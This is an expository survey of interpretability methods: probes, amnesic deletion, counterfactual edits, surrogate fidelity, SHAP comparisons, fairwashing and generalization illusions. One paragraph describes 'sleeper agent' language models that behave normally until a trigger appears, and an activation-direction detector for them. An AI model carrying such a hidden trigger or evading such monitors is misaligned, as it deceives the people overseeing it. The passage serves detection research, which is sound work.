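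Trying to remove age can make the network discriminate by age, as a small change to the loan network shows. Suppose the income unit takes graded values, and the network approves any applicant for whom it is above zero. The age unit is 1 for applicants over 40 and −1 for the rest, and the age probe gives the age unit a weight of 1 and the income unit a weight of 0.5. Two applicants, one older and one younger, have the same income, just above the cut-off, so the income unit is 0.2 for both and the network approves both. After the deletion, the income unit is −0.24 for the older applicant and 0.56 for the younger one, so the network refuses the older applicant and still approves the younger one.

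Kumar and colleagues checked this on trained classifiers that did not use a given property, because it had never varied in their training data. One classifier had to detect whether a sentence contained a number word, and the property to remove was sentence length. Repeated deletion eventually reduced its accuracy to 50%, and did so faster when length and number words were more strongly correlated. On a task about contradictions, where the property was the presence of words such as "never", accuracy also fell to the level of guessing whenever there was any correlation. The rule that a drop in performance means use would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion for all these classifiers.

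Stopping the deletion early doesn't solve the problem. In the sentence-length test, with labels that agreed 80% of the time, Kumar and colleagues examined the classifier when its accuracy began to drop. At that point, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the deletion.

### Replacing a value instead of erasing it

A counterfactual edit changes the property to another value instead of deleting it. In the loan network, one could switch the age unit from "over 40" to "under 40" and leave the income unit alone. No decision changes, so the test correctly shows that the network doesn't use age. The correlation between age and income doesn't matter here, because the edit doesn't have to remove every trace of age. But the edit must change only age, so a probe that puts some weight on income would make this test unreliable too.

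Edits of this kind also provide some of the best evidence that probes can find properties that a network uses. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe to predict from a language model's activations whether a verb should be singular or plural, then adjusted the activations to improve the probe's prediction. The model then did better on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. Networks therefore sometimes use the properties that probes can decode, but an intervention is needed to tell when they do.

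Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared removal methods with edits. They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door" and intervened on the number of the subject, "boy". They then used separate probes to check two things. Completeness measures how fully the intervention changed the subject's number. Selectivity, which here has nothing to do with control tasks, measures how well it preserved the number of the other noun, "keys". Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

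reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity).

The harmonic mean is low if either score is low, so a method can't score well by doing nothing or by changing everything. The table gives each method's most reliable setting in BERT's last layer. INLP is the repeated deletion method that amnesic probing uses.

| Method | Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
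|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | edit with linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | edit with a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP use the same probes. INLP deletes the directions that the probes find, while AlterRep pushes the activations to the other side of each probe's boundary. Before any intervention, BERT preferred the correct form of the verb 98.6% of the time. AlterRep reduced this to almost zero in most settings, which is expected if BERT matches the verb to the subject's number, as English grammar requires.

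Edits with nonlinear probes were the most reliable method in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three. The removal methods had low completeness scores, which may exaggerate how much information these methods leave behind. A probe should favor neither singular nor plural when an activation contains no grammatical number, but the checking probes were trained only on activations from real sentences, where the subject is always one or the other. Canby and colleagues regard this as a flaw in removal itself, because no real sentence corresponds to the erased state. That is a good reason to prefer edits.

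The behavioural test also used a property that BERT needs. It shows that edits can detect when a network uses a property, but not how often they would falsely indicate that it does, which is the error Kumar and colleagues exposed.

### Probe accuracy next to the effect of an intervention

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compares probe accuracy with the effects of activation patching in networks that count the objects in an image. Patching replaces some of the activations for one image with those for another. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those positions had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, but patching often changed the answer.

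Elazar and colleagues apply amnesic probing only to properties that a probe can decode, on the grounds that a network can't use anything else. The middle-layer result casts doubt on that reasoning but doesn't refute it, since the middle layers may be passing on intermediate signals from which later layers work out the count. Still, a researcher who intervened only where probes succeed would have missed the positions that mattered most.

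Some probes read a mixture of information that the network uses and information that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines an accurate probe that detects whether a statement is true from the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. The features most aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that mattered most to the model. Deleting the features that the probe and the model shared changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Deleting the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. The probe had therefore picked up some features that the model uses, but its weights didn't show which ones they were.

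Interventions also vary in how much they change a network's output. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) tests whether models that take speech as input use the speaker's emotion when they answer questions about it. The researchers swapped parts of the activations between matched recordings. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, swapping the part that feeds directly into the answer options changed the answer more often than a random swap did, by 2 to 36 percentage points. Swapping emotional information elsewhere in the activations changed the answer more often than a random swap by about 2 points at most. In one model, this information did affect the final scores, but usually too weakly to change which option scored highest.

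*Represented but Ignored*, a 2026 study of models that process audio, reports a different kind of underuse. Probes could decode more about prosody (features of speech such as stress and intonation) than the models' answers expressed. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the average for one kind of prosody, the answers shifted in the same direction. A strong artificial push might have effects that never occur in normal operation, so the researchers also swapped in activations from real recordings and got similar results. The models can therefore respond to prosody, even though their answers normally reflect only part of the information about it in their activations.

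An intervention can also disable a probe without removing the property. In *Beyond Accuracy: What Language-Subspace Interventions Capture, Remove, and Improve* (2026), researchers deleted the directions that seemed to encode a text's language, but a newly trained probe could still identify the language more than 99.7% of the time.

### When availability is what matters

A probe can still be used to find out what information is available. Barez and colleagues recommend probes as a first step in finding out how a network works. Probes take little enough computation to run on every layer, and they can suggest where a more demanding intervention is worth trying. Relying on probes alone to choose the layer is risky, since in the counting networks they would have pointed to the wrong one.

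Monitoring is an even clearer case, because an alarm only needs a signal that accompanies the behaviour, whether or not the model uses that signal to produce it. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, appears in the prompt. The detector compares a model's average activations on two small sets of prompts. For example, both sets might ask whether the model is doing something dangerous, with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The difference between the averages gives a direction, and the detector scores each new input by how far its activations lie along that direction. The detector ranked triggered inputs above normal ones more than 99% of the time, although the example prompts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

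Probe accuracy also matters for privacy. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) argues that a high probe score doesn't show how much a property shapes a network's activations, but accepts that probes can be indispensable for finding sensitive information. In its experiments on the speech model wav2vec2, a probe identified speakers with 94.5% accuracy, which is a privacy risk even if the model never uses the speaker's identity.

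The risk also extends to outputs that companies make public. Many commercial services let customers see the 20 highest logits for each token. Fedzechkina and colleagues simulated this restriction and found that a probe could still detect people in the photographs 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This small leak becomes much larger when more logits are visible, and vLLM, a popular tool for running models, can reveal any number of them.

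## Whether a faithful surrogate shows how the network computes

A surrogate, such as a short list of rules, can match a network on 98% of inputs without showing how the network computes its outputs. The surrogate's score depends directly on those outputs, whereas a probe can read a property that never affects them, but the score measures only how often the surrogate and the network agree. Suppose a lender's extracted rule is "refuse if income is low" and the network refuses the same people. If the lender tells a rejected applicant that the network refused them because of their income, it is claiming more than the agreement shows.

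Inferring from matching outputs that a surrogate reasons like the network requires assuming that identical predictions imply identical reasoning. This is half of what *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls the "Model Assumption", that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The other half, that identical reasoning produces identical predictions, is safe to assume but doesn't support the inference.

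### One function, two procedures

Two procedures can each decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The first counts the ones and checks at the end whether the total is odd. The second keeps a single bit in memory, which starts at 0 and flips at each one, and gives the final bit as its answer. Here is what each has in memory as it reads the string 1101.

| Digit read | Counting procedure | Flipping procedure |
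|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |

Consider two procedures that decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones. One counts the ones and checks whether the total is odd, while the other stores a single bit and flips it each time it reads a one. They give the same answer on every string, so each is a surrogate for the other with 100% fidelity on any evaluation distribution, and no test of inputs and outputs could tell them apart. But a probe could read the number of ones from the counting procedure's memory and not from the flipping procedure's. If a network solves the task by counting, and a researcher extracts a two-state automaton from it, the automaton will predict the network's answers perfectly but misdescribe how the network computes them.

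Perfect agreement does support conclusions about the function that both procedures compute. It is easy to see from the flipping procedure that the order of the digits doesn't matter and that changing any one digit reverses the answer. Because the two procedures always agree, both facts must also hold for the counting procedure.

### A rule that agrees for the wrong reason

A rule can also have high fidelity while using the wrong input, if that input is correlated with the one the network uses. The invented loan network approves applicants on income alone. Suppose again that 90% of applicants either have a high income and are over 40 or are neither. The rule "approve if over 40" then matches 90% of the network's decisions. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of 0.8, which just meets the standard that Biloš and colleagues set for a faithful rule. Yet the rule gives the wrong reason for every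 decision, including the 90% it predicts correctly. In the original example, where age and income were independent, the rule's fidelity was only 50%.

In this population, the network approves 90% of applicants over 40 and only 10% of the rest. The rule correctly describes this difference, which might well concern a regulator, but an auditor would be mistaken to conclude that the network uses age.

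Unlike the counting and flipping procedures, the age rule and the income rule give different outputs for some inputs, here the 10% of applicants who have only one of the two properties. The auditor can use those applicants to tell the rules apart. If every applicant had both properties or neither, no sample of real applicants would distinguish the rules, and the auditor would have to change an applicant's age and run the network again.

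*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a surrogate that may have misrepresented the model it was fitted to. COMPAS is a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to it and concluded that COMPAS depends on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

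An invented scoring system shows why nonlinearity matters here. Its score is the square of a person's number of past arrests. In group A, half the people have no arrests and half have two, while everyone in group B has exactly one. Now fit a linear surrogate that includes both arrests and group:

score = 2 × arrests − (1 if in group B).

This gives 0 and 4 for the people in group A and 1 for those in group B, so it matches the system perfectly. It also subtracts a point for belonging to group B, although the system never uses group membership and the two groups have the same average number of arrests. The surrogate needs the group term because a straight line can't match the square of the number of arrests. Including arrests in the surrogate therefore didn't ensure that the group term showed whether the system used group membership. Rudin presents this kind of error only as a possibility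 for COMPAS, and the system's secrecy makes it hard to check from outside.

### Comparing explanations as well as outputs

Several researchers have tried to measure internal faithfulness separately. In *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) call agreement in predictions "external fidelity" and agreement in the decision process "internal fidelity", which they describe as hard to assess. The usual approach is to explain the surrogate and the original model by the same method and compare the explanations, for example by ranking the features by importance in each model and correlating the rankings. The DFKI catalogue also lists the overlap between the two models' most important features and the similarity of their counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that would have led to a different decision.

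ShapGAP, a measure that Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Moral (2023), in *Beyond Prediction Similarity*, proposed for this purpose, uses an explanation method called SHAP. For a given input, SHAP takes the difference between the model's output and its average output and divides it among the features. It reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each feature with the average change in the expected output when its value is revealed. If φ(*x*) is the resulting list of values, then

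ShapGAP = average of ‖φ_s(*x*) − φ_f(*x*)‖,

where the bars stand for the ordinary straight-line distance between the surrogate's list and the network's. A score of 0 means that the explanations are identical.

In the loan example, the network outputs 1 for an approved applicant, and its average output is 0.5. SHAP assigns the whole difference of 0.5 to income and nothing to age. For the rule "approve if over 40", it assigns the whole difference to age. The distance between the two lists of SHAP values is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71 for every applicant, so ShapGAP detects the wrong rule even though the rule has 90% fidelity.

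This result depends on how SHAP fills in the features it hasn't revealed yet. The calculation above draws them at random from the whole population. Another version draws them from applicants who share the features already revealed. Once an applicant's age is revealed to be over 40, this version fills in a high income with 90% probability and attributes the resulting change in the network's expected output to age. For an older applicant with a high income, the network's values become 0.3 for income and 0.2 for age, and the rule's become 0.2 and 0.3. ShapGAP over the whole population falls from 0.71 to 0.20, although neither model has changed. The two explanations look alike partly because both are misleading. The network's explanation, for example, attributes two-fifths of the effect to age, which the network never uses.

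SHAP is only a loose proxy for the models' reasoning, although Mariotti and colleagues present it as one, because SHAP values depend only on which outputs a model gives for which inputs. The counting and flipping procedures therefore have identical SHAP values on every string, and their ShapGAP is 0. Counterfactuals have the same limitation. Both measures improve on plain fidelity because they compare the models on altered inputs that may be rare in the test data, but they don't compare the steps between input and output.

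These checks can also take a lot of computation. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) uses agreement between SHAP rankings to check surrogates for scientific simulators, because surrogates of different designs can be equally accurate and still rank the features differently. Ideally, the reference ranking would come from the simulator itself, but SHAP needs thousands of runs for each case, and researchers build surrogates because the simulator is too slow for that.

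*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation more generally, as a surrogate that answers a chosen set of causal questions about a system, and examines whether those questions could distinguish rival surrogates. Questions about typical applicants barely distinguish the age rule from the income rule, but asking what happens when only the applicant's age changes does distinguish them. Distinguishing counting from flipping requires questions about the memory. For example, changing the stored number from 1 to 3 doesn't change the counting procedure's answer, and the flipping procedure has no such state to change.

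### When one language model stands in for another

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study from Meta, investigated how often language models that agree on answers also agree on what those answers depend on. Unlike the other surrogates discussed so far, theirs were not fitted to the models they stand in for. Researchers who can't inspect a commercial model often study an open one and hope that the findings carry over. Chlenski and colleagues tested this on 55 pairs formed from eleven models in the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They left out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't reveal the probabilities that the method needs.

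Most of their results come from BoolQ, a set of 3,270 passages, each with a question to answer "true" or "false". For each prompt *x* they computed a model's log-odds,

ℓ(*x*) = log P("true") − log P("false"),

which is positive when the model favours "true" and grows with its confidence. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds. For each pair of models, they calculated the squared correlation (*r*²) between the two sets of log-odds and between the two sets of changes. Unlike the R² used earlier for fidelity, this *r*² doesn't penalise a model for using a different scale, so it equals 1 whenever one model's numbers are a straight-line function of the other's.

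The median *r*² was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences, and every pair had a lower *r*² for the deletion effects than for the answers. For the effects of deleting single words, the median was 0.168.

Random variation explains little of this, since repeated runs showed that noise alone would still allow an *r*² of at least 0.913 for any pair. For comparison, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's deletion effects among sentences with the same role and position in prompts where the models had given the same answers. The median *r*² was then 0.175, mostly because deleting the question pushes any model away from its answer. For sentences in the passage, *r*² was 0.017 with shuffling and 0.404 without it. The models therefore share some sensitivity to the content of the passage, but much of the variation is specific to each model.

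The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 is weaker evidence than it seems. For one pair, Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the *r*² between the log-odds was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 and 0.35 when Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by their correct answer. Two competent models both give high log-odds to most questions whose answer is "true" and low log-odds to the rest, which is enough to produce a strong correlation. Accuracy inflates fidelity in the same way. It inflates agreement on deletions less, because subtracting one log-odds from another cancels the part that depends only on the correct answer. The medians over all pairs show the same pattern.

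| Questions included | *r*² between answers | *r*² between deletion effects |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| both models right, answer "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| both models right, answer "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap between agreement on answers and agreement on deletion effects nearly closes within each class and reverses when both models are right. Keeping only the questions that both models get right narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower a correlation, so the reversal doesn't show that models agree better on reasons than on answers. But it does weaken the claim in an earlier abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* that agreement on predictions "substantially overstates" agreement in behaviour. The better-supported finding is that the models share less than half of the variation in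 deletion effects (*r*² of about 0.45). Agreement on answers was still useful for choosing a surrogate, because the pairs that agreed most on answers nearly always agreed most on deletions too (a rank correlation of 0.94).

Rewriting the instructions gave a starker result. Chlenski and colleagues did this for 400 problems about whether one statement follows from another, and measured how each model's log-odds shifted. The *r*² between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 was about 0.84 for their answers but below 0.1 for their shifts. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since these two models were the least repeatable in the deletion tests.

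Two models can attend to the same sentences without those sentences having the same effect on their answers. Attention, the weights that control how much a language model draws on each earlier token, was very similar across the open models, with a median *r*² of 0.904. But one model's attention to a sentence explained only about 0.2% of the variation in how deleting that sentence changed another model's log-odds. This comparison is slightly unfair, because attention is never negative while a deletion can shift the answer either way. Attention explained about 20% of the variation in the size of the effect alone, or 14% among sentences in the passage. Another internal measure, how far the deletion moved the surrogate's last-layer activations, explained 42.5% among passage sentences.

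A surrogate can also work better on some prompts than its average suggests. Chlenski and colleagues ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen 2.5-14B's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the top third, Qwen's most influential sentence was also GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other questions. Chance agreement in the top third would be 29%, and picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question gives 63%. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify these cases. Qwen also could not be used to explain other models' mistakes unless it made them too. When a commercial model was wrong and Qwen was right, the two relied on the same sentence only 40% to 49% of the time, even in the top third.

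All these tests vary the input, so they examine what the answer depends on but don't establish how the model computes it. Rules fitted to a network might also do better or worse than an unrelated model.

### Rudin's objection and the idealisation replies

Rudin makes the sweeping claim that explanations "must be wrong," because a readable model that matched the network completely would make the network unnecessary. Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, so nobody can rely on it in a particular case.

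This arithmetic overstates how well surrogates explain a network. The age rule agrees with the loan network on 90% of applicants but explains none of its decisions correctly. Rudin notes that a surrogate can match a network almost perfectly while using completely different features, and suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions". The age rule would be a fair summary, since older applicants do get more loans from this network.

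Rudin recommends using readable models from the start when the stakes are high. One such model, which has three rules about age and the number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS. This is a strong argument where such a model exists, but it is less useful for tasks like image recognition. Rudin accepts that neural networks have brought major gains there, though she thinks some readability is also possible.

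Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) defends surrogates by comparing them to idealised models in science. Fleisher breaks the objection to them into three premises: a surrogate computes a different function from the network, it matches the network imperfectly, and anything with both defects probably gives no significant understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never interacted, yet it helps students understand why gases behave as they do. A standard model of food-sharing among vampire bats assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, but it still helps explain how sharing could evolve.

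Fleisher argues that LIME's distortions have the same benefits. A weighted sum is simple enough for people to follow. Giving a feature a weight of zero signals that it makes no important difference. And because LIME uses only inputs close to the original, it concentrates on small changes, which a rejected loan applicant could plausibly make.

For Fleisher, someone understands why a decision came about if they grasp information about causal patterns, such as how the output would change if one input changed and the others stayed the same. The flipping procedure meets this standard as a model of the counting one, because it correctly predicts the effect of changing any digit. The age rule doesn't, because changing an applicant's age has no effect on the network's decision. So Fleisher's comparison with science supports surrogates that get the effects of the inputs right, even if they compute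 the output differently, but not those whose only support is high fidelity on correlated data. Fleisher agrees that surrogates, like scientific models, need evidence before people trust them, and concedes that current methods often disagree about which features matter and that deliberately deceptive systems can fool them, so well-supported surrogates may be rare for now.

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) makes a weaker claim for surrogates, drawing on constructive empiricism, a philosophy of science on which a theory only has to fit what people can observe. A surrogate must reproduce every available observation of the network, which is stricter than the usual practice of tolerating some errors, but it is not taken to describe the network's hidden rules or its behavior on inputs that nobody has tried. The age rule would fail this standard if the observations included even one high-income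 applicant under 40. But if age and income coincided in every record, the age rule and the income rule would both pass, and a rejected applicant couldn't learn from them which of the two mattered.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts that idealisation is legitimate in principle and asks which idealisations mislead. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution that assumed, for simplicity, that nitrogen from roads travels only 5 km. Nitrogen from farms could travel much further in the model, so farms took a disproportionate share of the blame, and the institute later dropped the assumption. The ideal gas law is also false, but the interactions it ignores make almost no difference to the result in the conditions where people use it. Sullivan applies to surrogates the view that a model may distort only what makes no difference.

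Sullivan considers several ways to turn this into a test. The "map" test requires *s(x)* = *f(x)* for every input, which is perfect fidelity. The "elimination" test requires the network's decision to stay the same when any features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant are removed. Either test can be relaxed so that its condition only has to hold with some minimum probability. With a minimum of 85%, the age rule passes the map test on the correlated applicants. It fails the elimination test because it treats income as irrelevant, and the network can't make its decisions without income. The income rule passes the elimination test because the network can make the same decisions without age.

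The elimination rule also has limitations. A surrogate that treats every feature as relevant passes automatically, which is one reason to require fidelity and simplicity as well. A network needs a value for every input, so "removing" a feature means replacing its value, and the result can depend on the replacement, as it does with SHAP. Sullivan knew of no experiment that implemented the rule. The rule also concerns only inputs, so it can't distinguish counting from flipping.

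Which distortions are acceptable also depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose a network refuses a loan applicant mainly because of her gender, but would have approved her with less debt. Advice to reduce her debt leaves out the main reason for the refusal, but could still get her the loan. Sullivan considers such advice legitimate as long as the lender makes clear that it doesn't explain the decision.

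## How far each score reaches beyond the inputs tested

Researchers compute fidelity and probe accuracy on a set of test inputs, but they usually want to draw conclusions about untested inputs too. How well the scores generalize depends mostly on whether the untested inputs come from the same population as the tested ones.

### What a sample guarantees

Suppose a surrogate gives the same output as its network on 3,000 inputs drawn at random from some population. If the two disagree on a fraction *p* of that population, the chance of drawing 3,000 inputs without a single disagreement is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when

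*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%.

If the extracted rules agree with the network on all 3,000 inputs tested, the disagreement rate is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce no disagreements less than 5% of the time. For *n* inputs with no disagreements, the limit is about 3/*n*. With a limit of 0.1%, there could still be 1,000 disagreements in a million loan decisions.

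The calculation assumes the researchers chose the surrogate before looking at the test inputs. If they tried 100 surrogates and kept one that matched on all 3,000, the limit rises to about 0.25%.

The limit also applies only to the population that the inputs came from. In a new population where no input is more than *w* times as common as before, each disagreement counts for at most *w* times as much, so the surrogate's disagreement rate is at most *w* times the old one. If some of the new inputs never occurred in the old population, no value of *w* is large enough, and the old score sets no limit.

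The same reasoning covers groups within a population. Looking only at a group that makes up 10% of inputs makes each of its members ten times as common, so *w* is 10. In general, if *d* is the overall disagreement rate and *g* is the group's share of inputs,

disagreement within the group ≤ *d* / *g*.

An overall fidelity of 95% therefore allows up to 50% disagreement within a group that makes up 10% of inputs.

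The same reasoning applies to a probe, with errors in place of disagreements. A probe that is 95% accurate overall could be right only half the time in a group that makes up 10% of the inputs, which is no better than guessing if the property has two equally common values. Testing the group separately gives a tighter limit on the error rate, but a random sample of 3,000 inputs includes only about 300 from the group. Even if the probe makes no mistakes on those, its error rate in the group could be as high as 1%.

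### Gaps between social groups

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how much fidelity differs between real groups. They trained models on four datasets to predict people's incomes, law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care, and re-offending. They then explained single predictions with LIME and SHAP, and imitated each whole model with a small decision tree and with an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The table shows, for neural networks, how many percentage points lower fidelity was for the group with the lowest fidelity than overall.

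| Dataset and groups | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, two sexes | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| bar exam, five racial groups | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| intensive care, two sexes | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| re-offending, two racial groups | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The gap is serious for the bar exam and for LIME on incomes, and small elsewhere. The bar exam figures may be somewhat too high, because they come from the worst of five groups in a test set of only about 2,000 students, and choosing the worst of several noisy results tends to overstate the gap. But the gap was only 2.0 points when LIME was applied to a logistic regression on the same data. A logistic regression is close to the weighted sums that LIME uses, so much of the larger gap probably comes from fitting a straight line to a curved function.

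On the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but the sex with lower fidelity was only 6.9 points below average. With two groups, the lower group's distance below average equals the other group's share of the records multiplied by the gap between them. The sex with higher fidelity must therefore make up about a third of the records. In this dataset that is women, so LIME imitated the network less accurately for men. Zewe's MIT news article about the study, *In bias we trust?* (2022), emphasises lower fidelity for disadvantaged groups, but Balagopalan and colleagues note that the minority doesn't always get the worst explanations.

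SHAP showed no gaps when it used every feature, because its values are then defined to add up to the model's output. Gaps appeared when the researchers restricted it to fewer features, as people often do to keep an explanation short. LIME's gaps for neural networks narrowed on three of the four datasets when the researchers gave it extra copies of the points it had got wrong. Balancing the number of records from each group had little effect on the gaps for most of the decision trees.

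These gaps matter to anyone who uses a surrogate to judge whether a network treats two groups alike. A common measure of unfairness is the difference between the groups' average outputs, such as their approval rates. In each group, the surrogate's average output equals the network's average plus the average error, *s(x)* − *f(x)*. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the surrogate's difference between the groups minus the network's therefore equals the difference between the groups' average errors. If a surrogate approves people the network refuses in one group, and refuses people the network approves in the other, it will misstate how differently the network treats the two groups.

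### Surrogates built to hide something

A company could exploit this on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagine one that fears an audit and shows the auditor a surrogate that is fairer than its real model. Their algorithm, LaundryML, labels a set of people with the real model's decisions and searches for a list of rules that minimises

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules,

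where unfairness is the difference in approval rates between two groups, and β and λ set how much unfairness and length count. It then forbids one of the winning list's conditions at a time and searches again, which builds up a collection of candidates. The company picks whichever is most convenient. On census incomes and the COMPAS re-offending data, Aïvodji and colleagues found rule lists that had high fidelity and were considerably less unfair than the models they imitated.

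Fidelity limits how much unfairness a surrogate can hide, because the surrogate's approval rate in a group can differ from the network's by at most the disagreement rate in that group. For an overall disagreement rate *d*, the gap in approval rates between two groups changes most when all the disagreements fall in the smaller group. If that group makes up a share *g* of applicants, the gap can change by up to *d*/*g*. At 95% fidelity, a surrogate can hide a gap of up to 10 percentage points if the groups are equal in size, and up to 50 if one group makes up only 10% of applicants. An auditor who can run the network doesn't have to rely on these limits, because they can calculate its approval rates directly.

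Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied surrogates that hide a feature instead of an outcome. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to decide whether a defendant is safe to release on bail. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but not the two facts the students most often wanted, along with three explanations of it. The model was a set of readable rules, so they could also show it to people directly. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the explanations, and answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

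| What the student saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| the model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| explanation with race, gender and the wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| explanation with neither | 97.3% | 70% |
| explanation with only the wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, but the difference between 10% and 88% is far too large for the small sample to explain. The three explanations had nearly the same fidelity, so the choice of features shown changed the students' minds. The researchers had told the students that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but this warning evidently had little effect.

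Comparing approval rates might not expose this kind of deception. An explanation can leave out race and still reproduce its effects through correlated features. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that such an explanation can even have perfect fidelity. In their experiment, the most trusted explanation disagreed with the model on only 1.8% of cases, so unless one racial group was very small, it must have preserved most of any racial gap in the decisions. As with the age rule, an auditor could expose the hidden feature by changing the input, in this case a defendant's recorded race.

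### Familiar brackets and new ones

Even a faithful surrogate can fail on inputs unlike those in its test set. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on small transformers trained on sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict the type of the next closing bracket, the network had to find the most recent bracket still open.

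The network finds it with attention. At each position it computes one list of numbers, the query, and compares it with another list, the key, at every earlier position. The better the match, the more attention that position gets. Friedman and colleagues simplified the queries and keys in the second of the network's two layers by keeping only the few directions along which they varied most in 1,000 training sequences. They left the rest intact, so this surrogate shares far more with its network than a set of extracted rules would.

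The network and its surrogate were tested on three kinds of new sequences. Some had the same pattern of opening and closing brackets as a training sequence but used different bracket types, some had new patterns, and some nested brackets more than ten levels deep. With only four directions, the surrogate made the same prediction as the network nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns the network was still almost perfect, but the surrogate often gave a different answer. Someone who had studied only the surrogate would have underestimated how well the network handles new patterns.

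Friedman and colleagues found the opposite effect with a different simplification. The network spreads its attention over several positions, and they replaced this with a rule that puts all the attention on the best match. The simplified version imitated the network well on both familiar and new patterns. On deeper nesting, where the network was about 75% accurate, the simplified version was slightly more accurate, so it hid some of the network's failures. Similarly, Eshbaugh's linear surrogate was more accurate than its network on homes in the highest income range.

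The first failure probably happened because the strongest directions capture only coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even. These features are enough for familiar patterns, but new patterns require finer distinctions that vary less in the training data. The familiar test sequences were also much shorter, with at most 30 brackets, but length can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers tested short and long sequences with new patterns separately.

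Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger transformers that predict the next character of computer code. The surrogates matched these networks more often on Java, the training language, than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The drop was largest for tasks that require precise copying. When they simplified one component that helps to repeat earlier words, agreement on repeated words was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for another language. But they found no gap for Java code with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because the next bracket in real code can often be predicted from nearby text.

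One can look for such gaps without knowing the correct answers. One measure in the DFKI catalogue compares fidelity on the test inputs with fidelity on slightly altered copies of them. But a small alteration rarely turns a familiar bracket pattern into a much deeper one, so this measure would probably miss the failures on deep nesting.

### Searching for disagreements

If disagreements between a network and its extracted rules are rare, searching for them works better than waiting for a random sample to include one. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) built this search into the extraction itself in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. A recurrent network reads a string one character at a time and updates its state, a list of numbers, after each character. In their experiments, the final state determines whether the network accepts or rejects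 the string.

Their method uses L\*, an algorithm from 1987 that learns an automaton by asking two kinds of question. The first is whether a particular string is acceptable, which the network answers directly. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, on which string it fails. Nobody can answer this by running the network, because there are infinitely many strings, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer:

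1. They divide the network's possible states into a few regions and treat each region as a single state. This gives a second, rough automaton.
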